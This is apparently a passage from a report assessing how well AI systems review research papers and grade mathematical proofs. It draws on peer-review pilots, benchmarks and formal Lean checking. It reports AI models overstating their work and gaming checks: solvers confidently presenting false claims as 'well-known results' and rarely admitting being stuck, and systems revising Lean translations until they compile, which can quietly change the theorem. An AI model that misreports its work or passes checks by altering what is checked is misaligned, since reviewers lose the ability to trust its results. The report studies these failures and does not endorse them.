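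AI reviewers also misread papers. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that keeps a log of its evidence. Two people checked 120 of its comments on 30 papers. The log supported 98% of the comments, but only 87% of the log entries they cited were faithful to the paper. The reviewer's mistakes were mostly misread tables and interpretations of results that the paper didn't support.

These systems find something wrong with nearly every paper, which is a larger obstacle to letting them decide alone. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. The judges called only three clearly false, so the "clean" papers contained many real or at least arguable faults. A journal that rejected every paper with a valid objection would publish almost nothing, so the reviewer also has to decide which faults matter.

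Suppose an AI reviewer accepted 90% of sound papers, and that half the submissions were sound and the others had one serious flaw each. If the reviewer missed these flaws as often as the best systems missed planted errors (29% of the time in astrophysics and 19% in machine learning), about 75% of the astrophysics papers it accepted and 83% of the machine learning papers would be sound. That could be good enough for choosing what to read, but not for relying on results in a safety decision.

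### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose review process ran from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by providing free use of its models.

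The system worked through each paper in stages:

1. It converted the paper to plain text and kept the original alongside it.
2. It examined in turn the paper's story (roughly, its problem and how it frames it), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code when examining evaluations and correctness, and search the web when examining significance.
3. It combined the findings into a draft review.
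4. It criticised the draft, looking for unsupported claims, missing details and conflicts with the paper, and then revised it.
5. A separate check looked for problems such as revealing the authors' identities, and people inspected the critical cases.

To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a baseline that wrote its review from a single prompt.

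| Where the error was | Planted errors | Baseline | Stage for that kind of error | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The full system found 500 of the errors, compared with 336 for the baseline, and did better on every kind of error. These included flawed evaluations, which take judgement about method to find and not just arithmetic. But condensing many findings into one review is a separate skill, and the final review left out some errors the system had already found. The stage devoted to significance identified 82 of the 154 significance errors, and the final review mentioned only 69.

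The stages helped on the benchmark, but the results don't establish that the reviews were reliable. The full system still missed 36% of the planted errors, and the benchmark did not measure how often it raised false objections to unaltered papers. The papers had also been public for months, so the model may have seen the original versions in training, which would make altered sentences easier to notice.

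### What authors and reviewers thought

Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee them. They received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 rated an AI review and 3,825 a human one. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements about the review, on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, including these five:

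- identifying technical errors (0.67 points better on average)
- raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61)
- suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54)
- suggesting improvements to the research design (0.49)
- thoroughness (0.48)

The AI reviews did worse on the other three. Respondents thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of novelty and significance.

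Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

These answers measure satisfaction, not accuracy. A long review full of specific criticisms can seem expert even if some are wrong, and a respondent who missed a flaw can't mark a reviewer down for missing it too. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and they chose whether to take part. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

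The survey supports using AI reviewers as assistants, because an assistant is useful only if people find its comments worth reading. It can't show how many flawed papers an AI reviewer would let through.

### Errors that researchers really made

Tests on real errors avoid the oddities of planted ones, but they can include only errors that someone has already noticed. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from problem reports on GitHub and from attempts to reproduce published results. They added 543 artificial mismatches, partly to cover fields outside AI. The best of the 22 models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found only 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%).

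The models had particular difficulty when the paper left out a detail that was in the code, when the material was long, and when the paper wasn't in their training data. All three are likely to be common in automated research, where the papers are new and AI agents can write large amounts of code. If the paper describes one experiment and the code runs another, the mismatch can be serious, but a reviewer who sees only the paper can't detect it, however good its reasoning.

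In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested reasoning models available in May and June 2025 on preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of a serious error. OpenAI's o3 did best. Zhang and Abernethy suggest using AI to check manuscripts for critical errors rather than to write full reviews, which would leave human reviewers more time for questions such as novelty and significance.

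*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in papers published in TMLR and at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The checker could propose a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. All of these papers had already passed human review, so the checker found mistakes that reviewers had missed. But the study started from the mistakes the checker found, so it can't measure how many the checker overlooked.

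The evidence that AI reviewers can find errors is weakest when a paper's reasoning doesn't support its conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych tested automatic reviewers on papers altered to contain such reasoning and concluded that the reviewers failed to detect it. Their study dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better. In evaluations a few months later, the AAAI-26 system found three-quarters of the planted flaws, but those were different errors, so the gap in results may come from the tests as much as from the models.

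Vishisht Rao and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who also worked on *FLAWS*, evaluated with colleagues how well several AI reviewers assess soundness. The journal TMLR is deploying one of these reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). That decision is weak evidence about how many errors the reviewer catches, because one that misses many can still be a useful assistant.

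Whether AI has matched human experts at finding errors, as meaning (a) requires, depends on how many errors people find, which may be very few. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. Conference reviewers are often short of time, and a specialist with a week for the task would presumably do much better. AI reviewers may already be better than a typical conference reviewer at finding wrong numbers and faulty equations, but a fair test would give both the same papers, and neither Zubeldia and colleagues nor Biswas and colleagues had human reviewers read their altered papers.

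## Can AI reviewers judge whether research is new, important and good enough?

Most studies of how well AI reviewers judge originality and importance compare their scores with those of human reviewers. This standard is weak because human reviewers often disagree about the same paper. Researchers use it because they can't add a known amount of originality or importance to a paper, the way they can plant a wrong number and count how many reviewers find it.

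### How much human reviewers disagree

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how often human reviewers disagree, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

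The results in 2021 were almost the same. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. In 24 cases each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

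Leike cites figures from 2021 as evidence that reviewing works, but they look weaker in detail. The two committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, but a reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed with a committee 77.3% of the time on average. The 94% agreement he cites on talks and spotlights appears to include all the papers that neither committee chose for one. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. For 26 of these 54 choices, the other committee rejected the paper.

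Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each 2014 score into the reviewers' shared opinion of the paper, the individual reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they corrected for harshness, personal opinion made up half of the variation in scores. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations seven years later, but the two were correlated among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

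This disagreement limits how well any AI reviewer can match human scores. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated the limit for the ICLR 2025 conference. Even a perfect predictor of the reviewers' shared opinion would have a correlation of only about 0.81 with papers' average scores. One human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.45 with the average of the other reviewers' scores.

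Agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right either, so it is better to have experts judge each criticism in a review or to wait and see what becomes of the paper.

### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. *Nature* and its sister journals had published all the papers, along with the original referees' reports. The AI reviewers read the same early manuscripts as the referees.

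GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as an agent that could open supplementary files, inspect the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the agents couldn't find the published papers or the referees' reports. Each AI review could make up to five criticisms and had to support them with quotations.

Scientists from the relevant subfield answered up to three questions about each criticism:

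- Is it correct and clearly stated?
- If so, how significant is it? A score of 2 meant that addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 meant that it was marginal (a typo, for example), and 0 meant that the reviewer should have left it out.
- If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism counted as fully positive if it got the best answer to all three questions. The scientists also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewers.

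| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2 had a clearly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the best human, while Claude and Gemini were about level with the best human and well ahead of the worst. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's 48.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for Claude's and 30.3% for Gemini's.

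The limit of five criticisms probably raised the AI reviewers' percentages. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and a referee who adds minor points to a list of major ones lowers their percentage. In absolute numbers, the best human reviewers received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. Significance was also hard to judge. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, compared with 86% for its correctness.

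The study is good evidence that AI reviewers can make criticisms worth reading. It can't show whether they would reject a bad paper, because all 82 papers were eventually published. The significance of a criticism is also different from the importance of the research, since a reviewer can find the most serious flaw in a paper without knowing whether the paper's question was worth asking.

### Knowing which faults matter

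The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted the 260 that described weaknesses into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that CERN keeps this material internally and that nobody expects the authors to share it. An outsider's complaint about a field's norms can be fair, and a reviewer that had absorbed them all would never make one, but an editor still needs to know whether a fault is specific to the paper or common to the whole field.

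Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In 37, the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the authors had described a calibration procedure for it, with an equation. Most of the praise was for laborious checks. Of 132 positive comments, 45 were about statistics and methods, and 28 were about reading the authors' code, which one scientist admitted they rarely do because it takes so long.

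Newer models don't clearly judge better. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, in which an AI system rates the criticisms. About 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were fully positive, but it made only 27% of the fully positive criticisms that human referees had made. The older GPT-5.2 scored 89% and 32%. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it found 42% of the human ones with no loss of quality, so the limit explains some of what it had missed. The AI rater is imperfect, especially on significance, though there it agreed with the scientists almost as often as they agreed with each other.

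A related problem is that the strongest models of autumn 2026 focus heavily on the appendix when they review papers. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) as reviewers of recent conference papers with long appendices. For ICLR 2027 submissions, an average of 62% of the weaknesses that these models listed involved the appendix at least partly. The figure was below 30% for the older GPT-5 and 8.4% for human reviews from 2020 to 2023, before AI assistance was common.

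Human reviewers often criticised the opening pages, where authors explain what problem they are solving and why it matters, but the AI reviewers almost never did. They instead compared the main text with details in the appendix and recommended more runs, controls and significance tests.

Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure whether the criticisms were correct, though they note that many were valid. An error in an appendix can be serious, particularly in AI-written research, where an agent might put most of its evidence there. Even so, the results suggest that recent models have become more thorough without getting better at deciding what matters. This fits the AAAI-26 pilot, in which the most common written complaint about AI reviews was that they judged novelty and significance poorly.

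### Scores that are too high and too similar

To reach a verdict, a reviewer has to weigh a paper's faults and merits and decide whether it is good enough. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) studied all 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which a detector had labelled as fully AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with both AI and human reviews, they tested how well the average score of each kind predicted the final decision. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time and the AI scores 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

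This comparison probably favours the human reviews, because the people who made the decisions could read both kinds and may have given less weight to reviews that seemed machine-written. Baumann and colleagues also ran AI reviewers on 60 of the papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.15 with the human scores and at 0.49 with each other. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude's averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

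The AI reviewers' written reviews were also too similar. Two AI reviews of the same paper were more alike than two human reviews, and the AI reviewers reused stock questions. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase of this kind appeared in even 1% of the human reviews. Baumann and colleagues' measure of similarity also picks up shared style, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the criticisms themselves. Among pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

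Some agreement is desirable, since two good reviewers should both notice a fatal flaw, but this much overlap is another reason not to count AI reviews as independent opinions. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel avoids most of the overlap. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer overlapped with human reviewers only slightly more than the humans overlapped with each other. The study also found that 26% of AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and about 82% of these were correct.

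AI reviewers' scores also depend on style. When Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 papers without adding experiments, the scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The models mostly changed the wording, for example by adding emphatic or cautious words, but they sometimes added interpretations that the results didn't support. Clearer writing can deserve a slightly higher score, but unsupported claims should lower it.

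Some models give weak and strong papers almost the same score. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Given only the text, the models gave all three groups average scores between 7.0 and 7.2. They also found only 12% of planted errors, or 22% when told to verify claims. When Qwen acted as editor, its decisions agreed with the conference's in 60.6% of cases, the same rate as accepting every paper with an average AI score of at least 6.

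Encouragingly, Alharbi found that the models' average scores changed by less than 0.1 points when the authors appeared to come from famous universities or from obscure, invented ones. The models gave nearly every paper a 7, which left little room for favouritism in the scores, but the authors' supposed affiliations made no significant difference to error detection either.

### Sorting papers and setting the bar

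Newer models can sort papers much better than that. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a commercial reviewing system on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected. Running on GPT-5.4-mini, the system scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers the system scored in the lowest fifth and chosen only 3% of them for talks. On a subset of 100 papers, the system did slightly better with the larger GPT-5.4, at 87%. GPT-5.4 with just a one-paragraph prompt reached 80%, and the difference could be due to chance.

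Georgantas founded the company that runs the system, but fixed the analysis plan before comparing any scores with outcomes. The sample is a bigger concern. A third of its accepted papers had been chosen for talks, a far larger share than at a real conference, and excellent papers are easier than ordinary ones to tell from bad papers. Huang and Zhou showed how much the sample can affect results when they had GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, score papers from their titles and abstracts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with human scores on 232 papers spread across the range of quality, but 0.20 on all 11,513 scored submissions to the conference, most of which were much closer to the borderline.

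Even an AI reviewer that ranks papers well may apply the wrong standard for accepting them. With a pass mark of 60 out of 100, the system that Georgantas tested would have accepted nearly every paper. Huang and Zhou found the same problem with GPT-4o-mini. At a pass mark of 6 out of 10, it failed only 0.5% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6.

Developers can correct for generous scores by raising the pass mark until the reviewer rejects the right share of papers. This improved GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but they still agreed with human verdicts far less than a single human reviewer's did, and rejecting every paper would have been correct more often. To choose the pass mark, developers need to know what share of submissions is weak. A conference can estimate this from past years, but a laboratory whose AI agents have just started producing papers has no such record. A pass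 mark that works for human papers may also be wrong for papers by AI agents.

Georgantas also found that when the system gave a weak paper a high score, human reviewers had often rejected the paper because its contribution was too slight, or because of a flaw that the system couldn't detect without running an experiment or rederiving a proof. Of the four usable subscores, novelty was the worst at separating accepted from rejected papers, although the differences were small.

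Assessing novelty requires both a search and a judgement. An AI reviewer can search the literature for the same result, and people can check what it finds. Deciding whether a small difference from earlier work is an advance is a matter of taste. A system could become very good at searching but still judge originality poorly.

### Predicting which research will matter

The other standard is what later happens to the research. Huang and Zhou collected citation counts for 126 of their ICLR 2025 papers. Human review scores had a correlation of 0.57 with citations, while the best AI method, in which GPT-4o-mini scored five papers at a time, reached 0.38. The other AI methods did worse. They could distinguish likely acceptances from likely rejections, but among accepted papers their scores had no significant correlation with citations.

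The five-at-a-time method was an exception. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.30 with citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores, so they may reflect something that the reviewers' scores don't. Huang and Zhou present this as an idea worth testing, because the sample is small and comes from one conference. They also cite a test in which GPT-4o-mini rated papers' potential to disrupt the field. Its ratings were worse than chance at picking out the 2% of ICLR papers that other ICLR papers cited most.

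It isn't clear how good human reviewers are at this either. Their scores predicted citations among accepted papers at ICLR 2025 but not at NeurIPS 2014. Citations are a rough measure of importance, and the comparison may favour human reviewers, because high scores get a paper accepted and accepted papers get more readers. The AI results come from small or older models, so they can't show how the frontier models of late 2026 would do.

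Citations also come too late to test much of research taste. Researchers need taste most when choosing between experiments that nobody has run, and many failed ideas never become papers. A better test would record a model's predictions about proposed experiments, run all of them, and compare the model's accuracy with that of experienced researchers. Running the experiments that everyone expected to fail would be expensive, but without them the test couldn't show how many good ideas a reviewer would have turned down.

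### The order in which AI systems have acquired reviewing skills

The evidence on checkable errors and on judgement suggests the order below. This order is inferred from separate studies that used different models, papers and standards, and has not been measured directly.

1. **Checking details.** The best systems of 2026 find most planted errors in numbers and equations when they have detailed instructions, and they read code that human referees skip. The evidence is strong, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Checking citations lags behind, partly because some systems don't look up the sources.
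2. **Making specific criticisms that are worth an author's time.** The evidence is fairly strong for criticisms of statistics and methods, because scientists rated them one by one and GPT-5.2 compared well with the best referees. It is weaker for noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from the results, where different tests have given very different answers.
3. **Picking out weak papers.** The evidence is moderate. Recent models do this well on one balanced sample, but older ones fail almost completely, and the standard is a noisy human decision. This skill may have arrived before the previous one, since the studies don't show which came first.
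4. **Weighing faults and setting a bar.** AI reviewers don't yet do this reliably. The evidence is fairly strong, because several groups found inflated scores and poor judgement of which faults matter, and the bias towards appendices appears in the newest models.
5. **Judging originality and importance, and ranking good papers.** No study described here shows that AI reviewers can do this reliably. The evidence that they can't is weak, because it comes mostly from older models, and nobody has a good standard to test them against.

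The order may partly reflect what researchers can measure. Progress is easy to see on tests with an answer key, but an AI system's taste could improve for some time before anyone could prove it. Humans also perform worst at the end of the list. An AI reviewer could therefore satisfy meaning (a) by matching human experts at ranking good papers, but still be far too unreliable for meaning (c), which requires choosing a laboratory's research without a human check.

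## What does mathematics show about the order?

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to compare AI's ability to review research with its ability to produce it, because a model can attempt a proof and grade other attempts at the same problem. Experts also usually agree on whether a proof works, and mathematics has the most reliable automatic checking of any field. If AI review falls behind AI production even in mathematics, that is a bad sign for fields where checking is harder.

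### Three kinds of checking

The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one. This barely tests the reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems collected from mathematicians, many with follow-up questions that a program can mark. In the latest results, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions but wrote complete, correct solutions to only 49% of the main problems.

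The second kind of check is to read a proof written in ordinary language and grade it, as a referee does. People do this slowly, and an AI system's reviewing ability matters most here.

For the third kind, someone translates the theorem and its proof into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects a wrong argument, however persuasive, but someone still has to judge whether the translation is right.

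### Grading with and without a reference solution

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench from 145 problems set in six major competitions between 2022 and 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, and five experts graded the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert graded the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

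The researchers then tested six models as graders. The table shows how far the models' grades were from the experts' on average, with a reference solution and a marking scheme and with neither. The last column shows how much the unaided models overmarked.

| Grader | Average error with both aids | Average error unaided | Overmarking when unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 0.92 |
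| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 2.84 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.61 |

Every model graded too generously without either aid. The marking scheme accounted for most of the improvement, and every model except o3 was slightly more accurate with the scheme alone than with both aids.

With both aids and several grading runs combined, the best grader could improve a producer's results considerably. When it chose among 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a simple judge that only called proofs right or wrong. Choosing by the experts' own grades would have averaged 4.62. Even the strongest producer got 6 or more points on fewer than 30% of the problems. Recognizing good proofs was therefore useful well before producing them was reliable,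 but the grader had been given a correct solution, which isn't available for an open problem.

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write solutions to 90 hard problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later grade them without a reference solution. Its grades were off by 1.76 points on average, slightly worse than the error from giving every solution the average grade (about 1.68). Most of the error came from giving too much credit to weak and incomplete solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model could reliably tell incorrect solutions, even subtly incorrect ones, from correct ones. It struggled to judge how much partial credit a failed proof deserved. It did this better when it could sort reference solutions by approach, pick the closest and build a marking scheme from it.

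Partial credit matters in research too. A failed proof may contain a useful lemma, and an editor needs to know whether a gap would take an afternoon to fill or would invalidate the paper.

Newer models still grade less consistently than experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of their 20 models on 48 solutions that people had prepared. These people took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors meant to lower the score by a certain number of points. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more. Two experts scored 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 without them.

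Some models did better with a more elaborate method, in which the model argues for each of the eight possible grades and then repeatedly tests which argument is fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63. But the method also needs a reference solution, and Ospanov and colleagues note that peer review of new theorems has none. The test has only six problems, and the strongest models of autumn 2026 may do better.

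### The same problems, solved and graded

The most direct comparison between writing proofs and grading them uses university mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 272 problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven models then graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows only minor gaps in the explanation.

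Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best solver, with 86.4% of its proofs passing, followed by GPT-5 Pro with 76.8%. The experts passed 67.7% of proofs across all five solvers. The next table shows results for three of the judges. Figures marked "about" are calculated from each judge's pass rate and the share of flawed proofs it passed.

| Judge | Flawed proofs it passed | Sound proofs it failed | Share of passed proofs that were sound |
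| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% | about 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | about 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% | about 73% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best judge overall, and keeping only the proofs it judged sound would raise the share of sound proofs from 68% to about 83%. An even higher share of Gemini's proofs were sound without filtering.

GPT-5.2 Pro's score as a judge is about 53% when rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model from the same company, produced passing proofs 77% of the time. The generator-verifier gap is therefore negative by more than 20 points, which means production was ahead of judging. This estimate is rough because the producer and the judge were different versions of the model. The pass mark also makes judging harder, because a proof that is almost right counts as flawed.

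That may explain why Mahdavi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about recognising wrong proofs. Many of their incorrect solutions were far from a proof. University-level models more often wrote well-organised, plausible proofs with a subtle but fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Better producers make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found with shorter problems.

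The models also tended to be worse at judging proofs in the fields where they were worse at solving problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the problems on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3% of those in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. Several models graded combinatorics proofs much too generously, and Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, some models were too strict and penalised proofs for omitting steps that experts considered too obvious to write out.

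AI systems have quickly become better at producing proofs for research-level problems, but the proofs remain hard to check. On IMProofBench, GPT-5.4 scored 49%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 32%. The models could search the web and run mathematical software, and each problem's author graded the solutions. Schmitt and colleagues found that a failed solution often contained a single false claim or unjustified assumption, confidently presented as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same wrong shortcut, so agreement between them could mislead a reader. The models almost never reported being stuck.

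Stronger unreleased models soon went further, and checking their work took longer. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge based on questions from mathematicians' own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed to solve or make substantial progress on long-standing open problems.

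In some cases, though, AI reviewers have found errors that strong producers and human experts missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing mathematics, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

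In another case, twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the draft and suggested fixes. So how a reviewer checks a proof can matter more than whether it uses the newest model, and a dozen rounds of checks can all miss the same error. These are individual successes, though, and they don't show how many errors OSVerify misses or how often it objects to correct proofs.

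In competition mathematics, the evidence suggests that production came first under meaning (a), which compares AI with human experts. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the best human score on the 2024 Putnam competition, while the graders that Ospanov and colleagues tested in 2026 still agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other. But DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved its score partly by checking its own drafts, so its lead in production depended on a good reviewer. Under meaning (b), the order varies, because models can recognise clear failures on problems they can't solve but often accept a strong solver's wrong but nearly correct solutions.

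### What a Lean check settles

Formal checking seems to avoid the whole problem, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs no matter how many an AI system submits. Axiom Prover leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, with 264 solved. AI is therefore producer-first under meaning (c) for results that people can state formally, because a program reviews the proofs.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one the author meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between the claim in the paper, the artefact that the tool checks (here, the Lean code), and the tool's verdict. Lean ensures that the verdict is correct for the code, but not that the code matches the claim.

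Eigner and colleagues summarise several ways this gap can open, drawn from work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen:

- A translator reads "odd" as "prime", and the code still compiles.
- A Lean estimate uses *m* + 5 derivatives where the paper has *m* + 4.
- Lean assigns the value 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set, so a quantity that doesn't exist appears to be well defined.

An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it may make such changes without intending to deceive anyone, because a slightly different theorem can be easier to prove. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. This rules out a perfect checker, but an AI reviewer could still catch most mistranslations in practice. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is one attempt to test whether such reviewers can tell if the formal statements in Lean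 projects match the mathematics. One reason for caution about leaving the job to AI is that a project translating 26 textbooks into Lean used mostly AI checkers, and the result contained many incorrect statements.

A formal proof can establish exactly the theorem in a paper without following the paper's argument. This difference became important after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. A month later, Bastounis and colleagues showed that parts of the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to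 the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. The code may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't verify the written argument that mathematicians are trying to learn from.

Even so, formalisation can save reviewers a lot of work. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to check made up a small fraction of the formal proof. A reviewer who trusts the kernel can concentrate on the definitions and the theorem and skip the thousands of lines between them.

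### The 722 manuscripts

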